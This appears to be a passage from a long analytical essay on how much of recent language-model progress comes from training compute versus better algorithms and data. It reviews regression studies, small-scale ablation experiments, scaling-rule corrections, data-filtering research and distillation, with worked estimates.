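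One would expect scale to dominate at the frontier and technique to dominate below it for several reasons. The leading companies all have good methods, so methods alone do little to set them apart. Their budgets can differ far more from those of ordinary developers, with the largest being thousands of times larger. Companies can also try many more variations on a small model than on a large one. Finally, a small model can learn from a larger existing one, but the best model in the world has no better model to imitate.

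The study's choice of examples reinforces the contrast, because the highest-scoring models tend to use a great deal of compute, while the smallest models above a score threshold tend to be unusually efficient. Both findings can be true of the same technology, and neither measures how much the next model would gain from better methods.

### How far the result holds

The frontier result depends heavily on the training compute of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. This estimate looks high. The *International AI Safety Report* says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and a commenter on Scher's post put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶.

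A compute estimate that is too high overstates compute's contribution and makes the individual model look inefficient, as in the table. With 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the same regression coefficients, compute would contribute 1.9 instead of 2.9, and the model's unexplained deficit would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.3. Compute would still be the largest source of improvement, but its share of the positive contributions would fall from about three quarters to about two thirds, much closer to the 60% in the older study than to 90%.

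Mertens and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek-V3, which they entered at 10^25.8 FLOP, but this figure also appears to be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 10^25.8 if N is the total number of parameters, but N should be the number used for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, 18 times less. Scher cites an Epoch AI estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a later model built on V3.

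The correction changes the conclusion for this pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B and scored 73% against Llama's 30%, a rise of 1.8 in log-odds. At 0.79 per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute explains about 0.5 of that 1.8, or roughly a quarter. The rest would have to come from better methods, better data or features of the individual model. This calculation is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset would also change the 0.79. The contributions in the published breakdown for this pair add up to 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5.

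The same error may help explain why DeepSeek, which is known for training cheaply, ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers.

For small models, the problem is that the study leaves out some of the compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. The study counts only this last stage, which makes Minitron's compute 50 times less than Flan-UL2's. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and including that makes Minitron's compute about six times more than Flan-UL2's.

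Microsoft's high ranking has a similar explanation, at least in part, because Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by larger models. Mertens and colleagues do include "teacher models" and good datasets in their definition of "secret sauce", and a company that already has access to a large model does save money this way, since it pays only the extra cost of the small one. But part of what looks like better technique in models below the frontier comes from the scale of the larger models that others trained.

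The 7.5-fold estimate of shared progress is also sensitive to which models are included. The study reports separate regressions for the smaller and larger halves of the major developers' models. Applying the same conversion to the smaller half gives shared progress of about 1.7-fold, which is too small to distinguish from no progress. The larger half gives about 51-fold, because a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47 in that group. Each half has only 61 models, so neither estimate is very reliable. Still, the result for larger models suggests that the main regression may overstate the effect of compute at the frontier.

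The timing is also odd, because all the shared progress occurred between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. This probably reflects the makeup of the dataset rather than a real pause in 2024. Much of the dataset consists of modified versions of older models, and 770 of the entries derive from only 211 base models. Somebody who uploads a modified 2023 model in late 2024 adds a data point with a recent date and old methods, which hides progress.

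Other checks were more favourable. Each source's share of the overall variation hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues measured time in quarters or months. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, compute still accounted for about three quarters of frontier performance. Shared progress rose to 11-fold on that test, and the gap between one developer's models rose to 186-fold.

The data end in March 2025, and the study excludes ten reasoning models because the compute they use while answering could not be counted. Including them reduced the share of frontier progress attributed to scale, though scale remained the largest source. The regression fits GPT-5, which came later, badly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI had previously used about 100 times more training compute for each generation, but GPT-5 used less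 than GPT-4.5. Yet on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. That gap is about a year of ordinary progress at the frontier, and the regression would attribute a negative share of it to compute. GPT-5 does use more compute to answer a question, but none of these studies measures that.

No one seems to have published a detailed reply to the study, and extending it to newer models would be difficult. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capability index at 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Researchers can measure these models' capabilities within days of release, but to estimate a residual they also need the training compute, which the leading companies rarely disclose.

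## Controlled experiments on architectures and training methods

Experimenters don't need the companies' compute figures if they train models themselves with an old method and a new one, on the same text, and count the operations each uses. But university groups can usually afford only models tens of thousands of times smaller than those at the frontier.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, used such experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. The changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in small models. They concluded that most of the remaining gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with training compute.

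### The gain as a function of compute

Most earlier studies treated the compute-equivalent gain as a single number, whereas Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function. For an old method A and a new method A′, f(C) is the factor that makes this true:

performance of A′ with compute C/f(C) = performance of A with compute C

Suppose f is 8 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 30 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The new method then needs an eighth of the compute to match an old-method run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, and a thirtieth to match one of 10¹⁸ FLOP. If f is the same at every scale, the improvement is scale-invariant, and one test at any size is enough to measure it. If f rises with C, a test in a small model will understate the improvement in a large one.

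### Ablations in small models

The team started from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and modern components. They reverted one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Separate gain |
|---|---|---|
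| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Sinusoidal position signals | 1.44 |
| Normalisation before attention | Normalisation after attention | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass through a network so that they stay in a stable range.

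The team also built a "retro" transformer, which reverted four things at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position signals and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains from these changes predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that carries a running memory from word to word and was the standard design for language models before the transformer. The predicted improvement was 21.7-fold and the measured one was 7.9-fold. The switch from an LSTM to the retro transformer accounts for about a sixfold gain in both calculations, so nearly all the discrepancy comes from the four smaller changes.

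Gundlach and colleagues compare removing one improvement from a modern model to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in the Model T. The parts of a good design suit one another. Adam, for example, helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used simpler optimisers. Removing one part therefore also makes the others work less well, and adding up the losses from removing each part in turn counts some of that damage more than once.

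Part of the discrepancy may arise because the combined gains come from curves fitted through models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. The combined gains measured from individual runs are 2.7 over the retro transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. On that basis, the retro transformer is about 2.2 times as efficient as the LSTM, and the predicted total would be about 7.8 instead of 21.7. That would still overstate the measured gain, but by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2.7.

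Estimates from other papers put the gain at 2-fold for mixtures of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Including these gains brings the total in small models to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

### Transformers against LSTMs

To see whether the gap closes at larger scales, the team trained one-layer LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each design they took the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a curve:

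L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which measures how quickly the rest of the loss falls, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Halving the removable loss therefore takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM, but about 1,700 times as much with a modern transformer.

On the two curves, an LSTM with compute C has the same loss as a retro transformer with compute T when C = k × T^(0.089/0.067), where k is a constant. The ratio C/T is therefore proportional to T^0.33, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute roughly doubles its advantage.

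In the experiments, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating the curves to compute levels typical of 2017 gives an efficiency gain of about 77-fold, close to the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found on one translation test.

Switching from SGD to Adam hardly changed the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also treat the modern and retro transformers as having the same slope. But even the small difference between exponents of 0.089 and 0.093 would roughly double the value of the newer components over seven orders of magnitude. "Scale-invariant" is therefore an approximation that works well within the range of the experiments but less well beyond it.

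### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, 100 times as much compute meant 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that both should grow about equally, so tenfold each for the same increase in compute. Later work traced Kaplan's error to small test models, an incomplete parameter count, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

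Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of the correction without running experiments. They took Hoffmann's scaling law as the truth, worked out the loss under Kaplan's rule, and asked how much less compute would reach the same loss under Chinchilla's:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738/C^0.2482 + 20.34/C^0.0756)^6.512

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
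| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 |

The two rules agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP and diverge above it. With 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The first model is so large that its size limit causes almost no error, but it is trained on too little text.

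In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, gives two reasons why the correction took two years: it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it meant paying for many large runs. By his account, both the discovery and its value depended on scale.

The table shows what developers would have lost by following Kaplan's rule, but nobody knows how many followed it. The figure for 10²⁶ FLOP is especially artificial, since a developer would probably have noticed such a large mistake long before reaching that scale.

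### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, but the largest training runs that year used far more compute.

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
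| Product | About 3,400 | 100% |

The published total is 3,360, and the difference is due to rounding. The 2.6 is the product of the 1.3-fold gain from the newer transformer components and the estimated 2-fold gain from mixtures of experts. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

A factor of 6.5 remains between 3,360 and 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest it could come from better data and tokenizers, many small innovations, or errors in their exponents. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose abstract is in the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, put the total at 6,930.

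At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction gives only about a 20-fold gain. Moore's law alone would have improved hardware about 32-fold over ten years. Someone training only small models would therefore have seen hardware improve faster than algorithms, although the usual account is that algorithms improved faster.

### What the "rate of algorithmic progress" measures

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the progress of a hypothetical company against two references. The company trains a new model each year with 4.1 times as much compute as the last, which is the historical trend for notable models. Every model is the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer, and the company never changes its methods.

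The measured rate of progress for the same models depends on the baseline. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens with compute. For example, a 1,000-fold gain in one year would become about 1,630-fold the next and 2,660-fold the year after. Their gain over dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2-fold, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero.

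The growth of a compute-equivalent gain has two parts:

growth of ln f = improvement at fixed compute + γ × growth of ln C

The first part is what new methods add at a fixed budget. In the second part, γ measures how strongly the gain from existing methods depends on compute. For the company in the example, the first part is zero. Its γ is about 0.35 when the comparison is with LSTMs, and multiplying that by ln 4.1, or 1.41, gives 0.49, which corresponds to growth of 63% a year. When the comparison is with dense transformers, γ is zero.

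A "rate of algorithmic progress" therefore has a definite value only for a specific older method used as the comparison and a specific change in compute over time. The rate can also stay high for years after the last useful discovery.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, illustrates the difference with numbers from the earlier version of the study. With compute rising along its historical path, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so somebody who already had a transformer in 2017 would have seen much slower progress.

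This does not prove that Ho and colleagues mistook the effect of compute for the effect of time. As a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out, their data include many models from after 2018 that used different amounts of compute. If later models had been no better than earlier ones of the same size, the regression should in principle have shown no progress. In practice, it is hard to separate the effects of compute and date with this regression, and Ho and colleagues assumed the same scaling exponents for LSTMs and transformers, which the experiments contradict.

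### Objections to the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments reached roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the headline result is for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about five orders of magnitude higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho broadly accepted the argument but called a similar step in the earlier version "heroically extrapolating". He noted that scale dependence might itself change with scale, and that the curves need not stay straight. Gundlach had told him that the project was short of compute.

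The sensitivity analysis in the current version shows that the total depends heavily on the slopes. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, while holding the curves in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. If the curves aren't held in place, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, though those extremes would also contradict the team's measured losses. The total is therefore too uncertain to confirm or refute the 22,000-fold estimate. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain is more reliable, because it held in all these variations.

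Evidence from other studies on the slopes is mixed. One study of speech models found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. Several others found that changing the architecture or the optimiser hardly affects the slope, and some theorists expect it to depend mainly on the data.

Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers but have published little on enlarging LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that an LSTM with better settings might have had a steeper curve, which would shrink the transformer's growing advantage. They did tune the learning rate for each design. Removing dropout, a safeguard against memorising the training data, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The two-layer LSTMs they tried did worse at every size and had a flatter curve.

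Other choices may still have hurt the LSTM. During training, its error signal passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could attend to 128. But 128 tokens is very short by current standards, and longer texts would probably have favoured the transformer. Such comparisons can also mislead when one method is poorly tuned. For example, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until more careful tuning closed most of the gap.

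**Mixtures of experts.** The estimate treats the mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold gain, but several studies suggest that this gain grows too. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group. They found that the advantage over dense models rises with compute as a power law, and as the model uses a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. They predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a model that has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion of them per token. On a trillion tokens of text, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that took over seven times as much compute. The mixture-of-experts run used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so this result needs far less extrapolation than the one for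 LSTMs.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), an earlier report on the same family of models, found that the advantage grew between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) also found that the advantage grows with model size and training budget. Its size is less certain. Forethought reads these 2024 results as a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly three times what Tian and colleagues predict at 10²² FLOP. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), describes conditions under which adding experts mainly shifts the scaling curve without changing its slope.

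Replacing the 2-fold estimate with 7-fold would raise the total from about 3,400 to about 12,000, and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. Seven-fold is probably too high for 2023, because such sparse models became common later. With the higher estimate, the example company that never alters its methods would no longer show zero progress against dense transformers, although it would show zero against an earlier mixture of experts of the same design. The objection therefore corrects a number in the study but strengthens the study's main argument.

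### Two other inventories

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already proposed a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They sorted innovations into "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which help little or do harm until compute is large. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts, both compute-dependent by their classification. They estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each for rotary position embeddings and layer normalisation, which they classed as compute-independent.

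They then added several innovations to small versions of GPT-2 and counted how many training steps each version needed to match the unmodified model.

| Innovation | Their class | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
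| The three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same calculations but moves less data, so it takes less time. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. Multi-query attention saves memory, mainly when a model is generating answers. Sparse attention compares each word with only some of the earlier ones.

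The results only partly fit the labels. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. If that continued, these changes would be worth very little in large models. The two compute-dependent changes improved with size, but neither reached the break-even value of 1. Two model sizes this close together can't establish a trend, and each run stopped after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of full training.

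These experiments did not show the large interactions that Gundlach and colleagues reported. Multiplying the three separate gains gives 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, close to the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. The results may differ partly because Sanderson and colleagues added parts to a plain model, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a finished one. If parts depend on one another, removing them overstates their separate value, but adding them does not.

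Byrnes's inventory covers more kinds of change and relies more on judgement. Byrnes, who reports having no experience of training language models, divides what has happened since 2018 into five groups:

- **The learning algorithm itself.** Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, Byrnes guesses at less than 10-fold in total, or about 30% a year. This includes 2- to 3-fold for mixtures of experts, under 1.5-fold for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2-fold for newer methods.
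- **Long context.** Several changes to attention reduced the memory that a model needs to work with long documents. Byrnes considers them very important but found no way to put a number on them.
- **Optimisation for particular hardware.** This work never ends, because the hardware keeps changing, but the gain has a ceiling. A chip can't be more than 100% busy.
- **Data.** This includes material from paid experts and text that larger models generate.
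- **New abilities.** Learning from human feedback, long reasoning and the use of images change what a model can do, so a saving in compute describes them poorly.

The hardware group shows how the contribution of engineering can be missed. A commenter on the post collected published figures for utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that large training runs achieve. It was 30% in a 2019 run on a single chip, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and about 39% for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025, on 32,000 chips. Utilisation hardly rose, but keeping thousands of chips as busy as one took much work. A study that measures operations will count the result of that work as compute.

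A company may count engineering work that raises chip utilisation as an improvement in methods. Suppose buying more chips lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while an outsider sees only a larger training run. Multiplying the efficiency gain by the growth in training compute would count the improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of a 4-fold annual gain includes some such double counting.

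In other comments, readers disputed that the list was complete. One listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including the optimiser Muon, which the commenter estimated gives about a 2-fold gain. A member of the research team replied that these methods were important but fell outside the study period, which ends in 2023.

Byrnes checked the inventory against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to optimisation and 8-fold to better data. The total is solid, but the split is a guess, chosen to see whether the inventory could explain the total. Even so, costs fell roughly 100-fold without counting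 better hardware, at the same capability level, which shows that progress at small scale need not be slow if data and engineering are included.

### Why the largest gains favour scale

Perhaps large models simply offer more room for improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest another explanation in an appendix. They begin with the usual assumption that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T, and compare it with an extreme alternative:

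C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. Capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and doubling A changes nothing because there is too little compute to use the better algorithm. Doubling T raises capability fourfold, to 400. Once T exceeds 100, better algorithms become useful again. In this version, a laboratory with fixed compute would eventually stop improving, however good its researchers were.

Cunningham and colleagues think the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues rules out the simple product, which is a stronger conclusion than the extrapolation supports. But they also question what the bias toward scale implies. Laboratories expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that would pay off in larger models. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would ever have, and could not have tested them. Economists call this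 directed technical change, meaning that the direction of research depends on which inputs are becoming abundant. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

The history of the two main changes only partly supports this. Chinchilla's rule fits well, because the correction made almost no difference at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP, so only people planning larger runs had much reason to look for it. The transformer fits less well, because its inventors were building a translation system and it already beat its rivals at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Later growth in compute may have favoured the transformer over other designs without prompting its invention. Nanochat suggests that people can find substantial savings when they aim at a small, fixed target, but much of that saving may come from data. Nobody has run the direct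 test, which would be to give comparable research teams different compute limits and compare the methods they develop.

Compute also affects which ideas researchers recognise. They could easily dismiss a method that gives a 1.2-fold gain in a small test, even if it would give a 50-fold gain in a large one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025), Henry Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago study, discusses an objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress had not slowed even though few groups could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many effects that an academic group would miss. The two positions are compatible if most scale-dependent methods look promising at intermediate sizes.

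### Dividing the credit

Because the gain from an innovation can depend on scale, its measured contribution depends on whether it is counted before or after the growth in compute, even on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer improved compute efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and that the transformer and Chinchilla's rule together improved it about 1,300-fold at 2023 levels. Compute grew about 4,750-fold between 2017 and 2023.

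The new methods' share of the total logarithmic gain depends on whether they or compute are counted first. If the methods are counted first, they are credited with a 77-fold gain, and their share is 28%. Compute is then credited with its own growth and with raising the methods' advantage from 77-fold to 1,300-fold. If compute is counted first, it is credited only with its own growth, and the methods' share is 46%. The Shapley rule, which averages the two orders, gives 37%. No further measurement would settle which figure is right, because the disputed part of the gain required both the new methods and more compute.

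A scale-dependent improvement needs scale to realise its value and also changes how much additional compute helps, so the gain can't be credited to ideas or scale alone. On the fitted curves, ten times as much compute cuts reducible loss by about 14% for an LSTM and 19% for a modern transformer. The transformer thus gave companies a better reason to spend on larger training runs, which in turn increased its value.

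## Evidence on training data, reinforcement learning and reasoning

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text and stopped after pretraining, so their experiments could not show how much models gain from better text or from the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining. Companies have changed both a great deal since 2019.

### Training recipes against training text

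In September 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment that separates the effects of better models and better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they picked one public collection of text and one open training recipe (a network design with its optimiser and settings). The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger scrape of the web, which its makers filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

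Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of training recipe and text, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size for each combination. A model's loss depends on the text it has to predict, so they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text improved results as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the text accounted for 66% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

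Patel and Han consider the gains mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a formula that adds one value for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings overlap more than this suggests. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for the recipe, gives 44, whereas changing both at once gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The newer recipe may help less at the smaller scales where a model with the newer text already matches the old score. With a joint gain of 15, data's share is 92% if counted first and 52% if counted after the recipe, for a Shapley average of 72%.

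The choice of test also matters. Models trained on The Pile, which combines 22 sources, including medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. But the ten benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary web prose, and a programming test might have reversed the order.

Patel and Han warn that their runs were extremely small and that they tuned little besides the learning rate. They also think compute savings are the wrong measure of what model research achieved, because its main contribution was to make larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle. A fix for these problems saves almost no compute in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would not have failed without it.

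According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original transformer could in principle handle text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit its memory demands left the chips almost idle. In 2019, multi-query attention removed much of that memory demand but somewhat reduced quality, and later variants restored most of the lost quality. Patel and Han limited every model to 2,048 tokens at a time, so these improvements could hardly affect their results.

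### Millidge's argument

A year earlier, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had predicted roughly this outcome. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argued that forecasters call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic", although much of it comes from better data. The main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Their architecture and training setup are almost identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from miscellaneous web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the benchmarks.

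Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so part of its advantage is ordinary scale, and the comparison does not show how much. Spending on training data provides some further evidence. Scale AI and Surge AI, which prepare such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI companies. The money pays doctors and people with PhDs to write questions with worked answers. It also pays for practice environments, such as close copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites, where models learn to carry out tasks.

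Millidge admitted that the argument rested on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing it by training designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each of those years, with equal compute. Patel and Han's grid comes close to that test, and its results support Millidge's argument at small scale.

If Millidge is right, some measured progress is narrower than it looks, because models trained on questions like those in a benchmark can score higher without improving at everything else. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, a subject nobody tests. Epoch AI concludes that training aimed at benchmarks probably inflates estimates of software progress, but not by much, because models generalise to some extent.

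### Filtering at larger scales

Much of the improvement in public text collections has come from filtering out pages that look useless. But a strict filter leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal, Maini and colleagues found this problem in models that learn from images and captions. In short training runs, keeping only the top 10–20% of the data gave the best results. With 20 times as much training, the loosest filter, which kept 40%, did better than these stricter filters.

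Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, went further and tested whether a language model with enough compute needs its training data filtered at all. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better with any of the four looser filters than with the unfiltered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filters, after enough passes through the data.

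Mohri and colleagues also shuffled the words in extra documents and added these to the training data. The 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with the shuffled documents than without them, except at the largest amount, eight times the original text. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model, unlike a small one, has enough capacity to learn from bad text without disturbing what it learned from good text.

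This does not mean that companies should stop filtering now. For the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text from one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs. The projection extrapolates from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the archive. They also expect false statements to remain harmful, because a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. The experiments only concern the selection of existing pages, so they are not evidence against paying experts to write new material.

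Still, filtering seems to help less as compute grows, while the transformer's advantage seems to increase. For frontier models, the gain from data may therefore be smaller than the 12.0-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain from recipes may be larger than 3.7-fold. Nobody has published the same grid at a scale large enough to show whether data would still give the largest gain.

### Idea, engineering or resource

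"Better data" covers several kinds of work. Training a classifier to predict which pages will help a model is an idea somebody had to come up with. Extracting clean text from billions of badly formatted pages is engineering. Paying doctors to write answers is closer to buying chips, since a company can get more answers by spending more.

How better data is classified greatly affects how much of the growth is credited to scale. In the earlier example with 5-fold growth in compute and 3-fold software progress, compute accounts for 59% of the growth. Suppose that 66% of software progress comes from data, as in Patel and Han's experiment. Better data then accounts for 27% of the total and better models for 14%. Scale therefore produced 59% of the growth if better data counts as a method, and 86% if it counts as a resource that companies buy.

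These numbers come from different studies and only illustrate the point, but they raise the same problem that the transistor did for Project Hindsight. To find the current constraint, it would be more useful to know what a company must do to improve its data further. Money is the limit if the company only has to hire more experts, while ideas are the limit if nobody knows what the experts should write. Public spending figures are not enough to tell which of these is true.

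### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one, transfers the results of one training run to the next. Training on text that a large model has written does the same. Both make training compute hard to count.

DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of the compute that BERT had needed, a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency if only the student is counted. But the student could not be trained without the teacher, so if BERT took 100 units of compute, the two models together took 103, which is more than BERT alone for a slightly worse result. If ten such students share one teacher, each accounts for 13 units, and the saving is about 8-fold.

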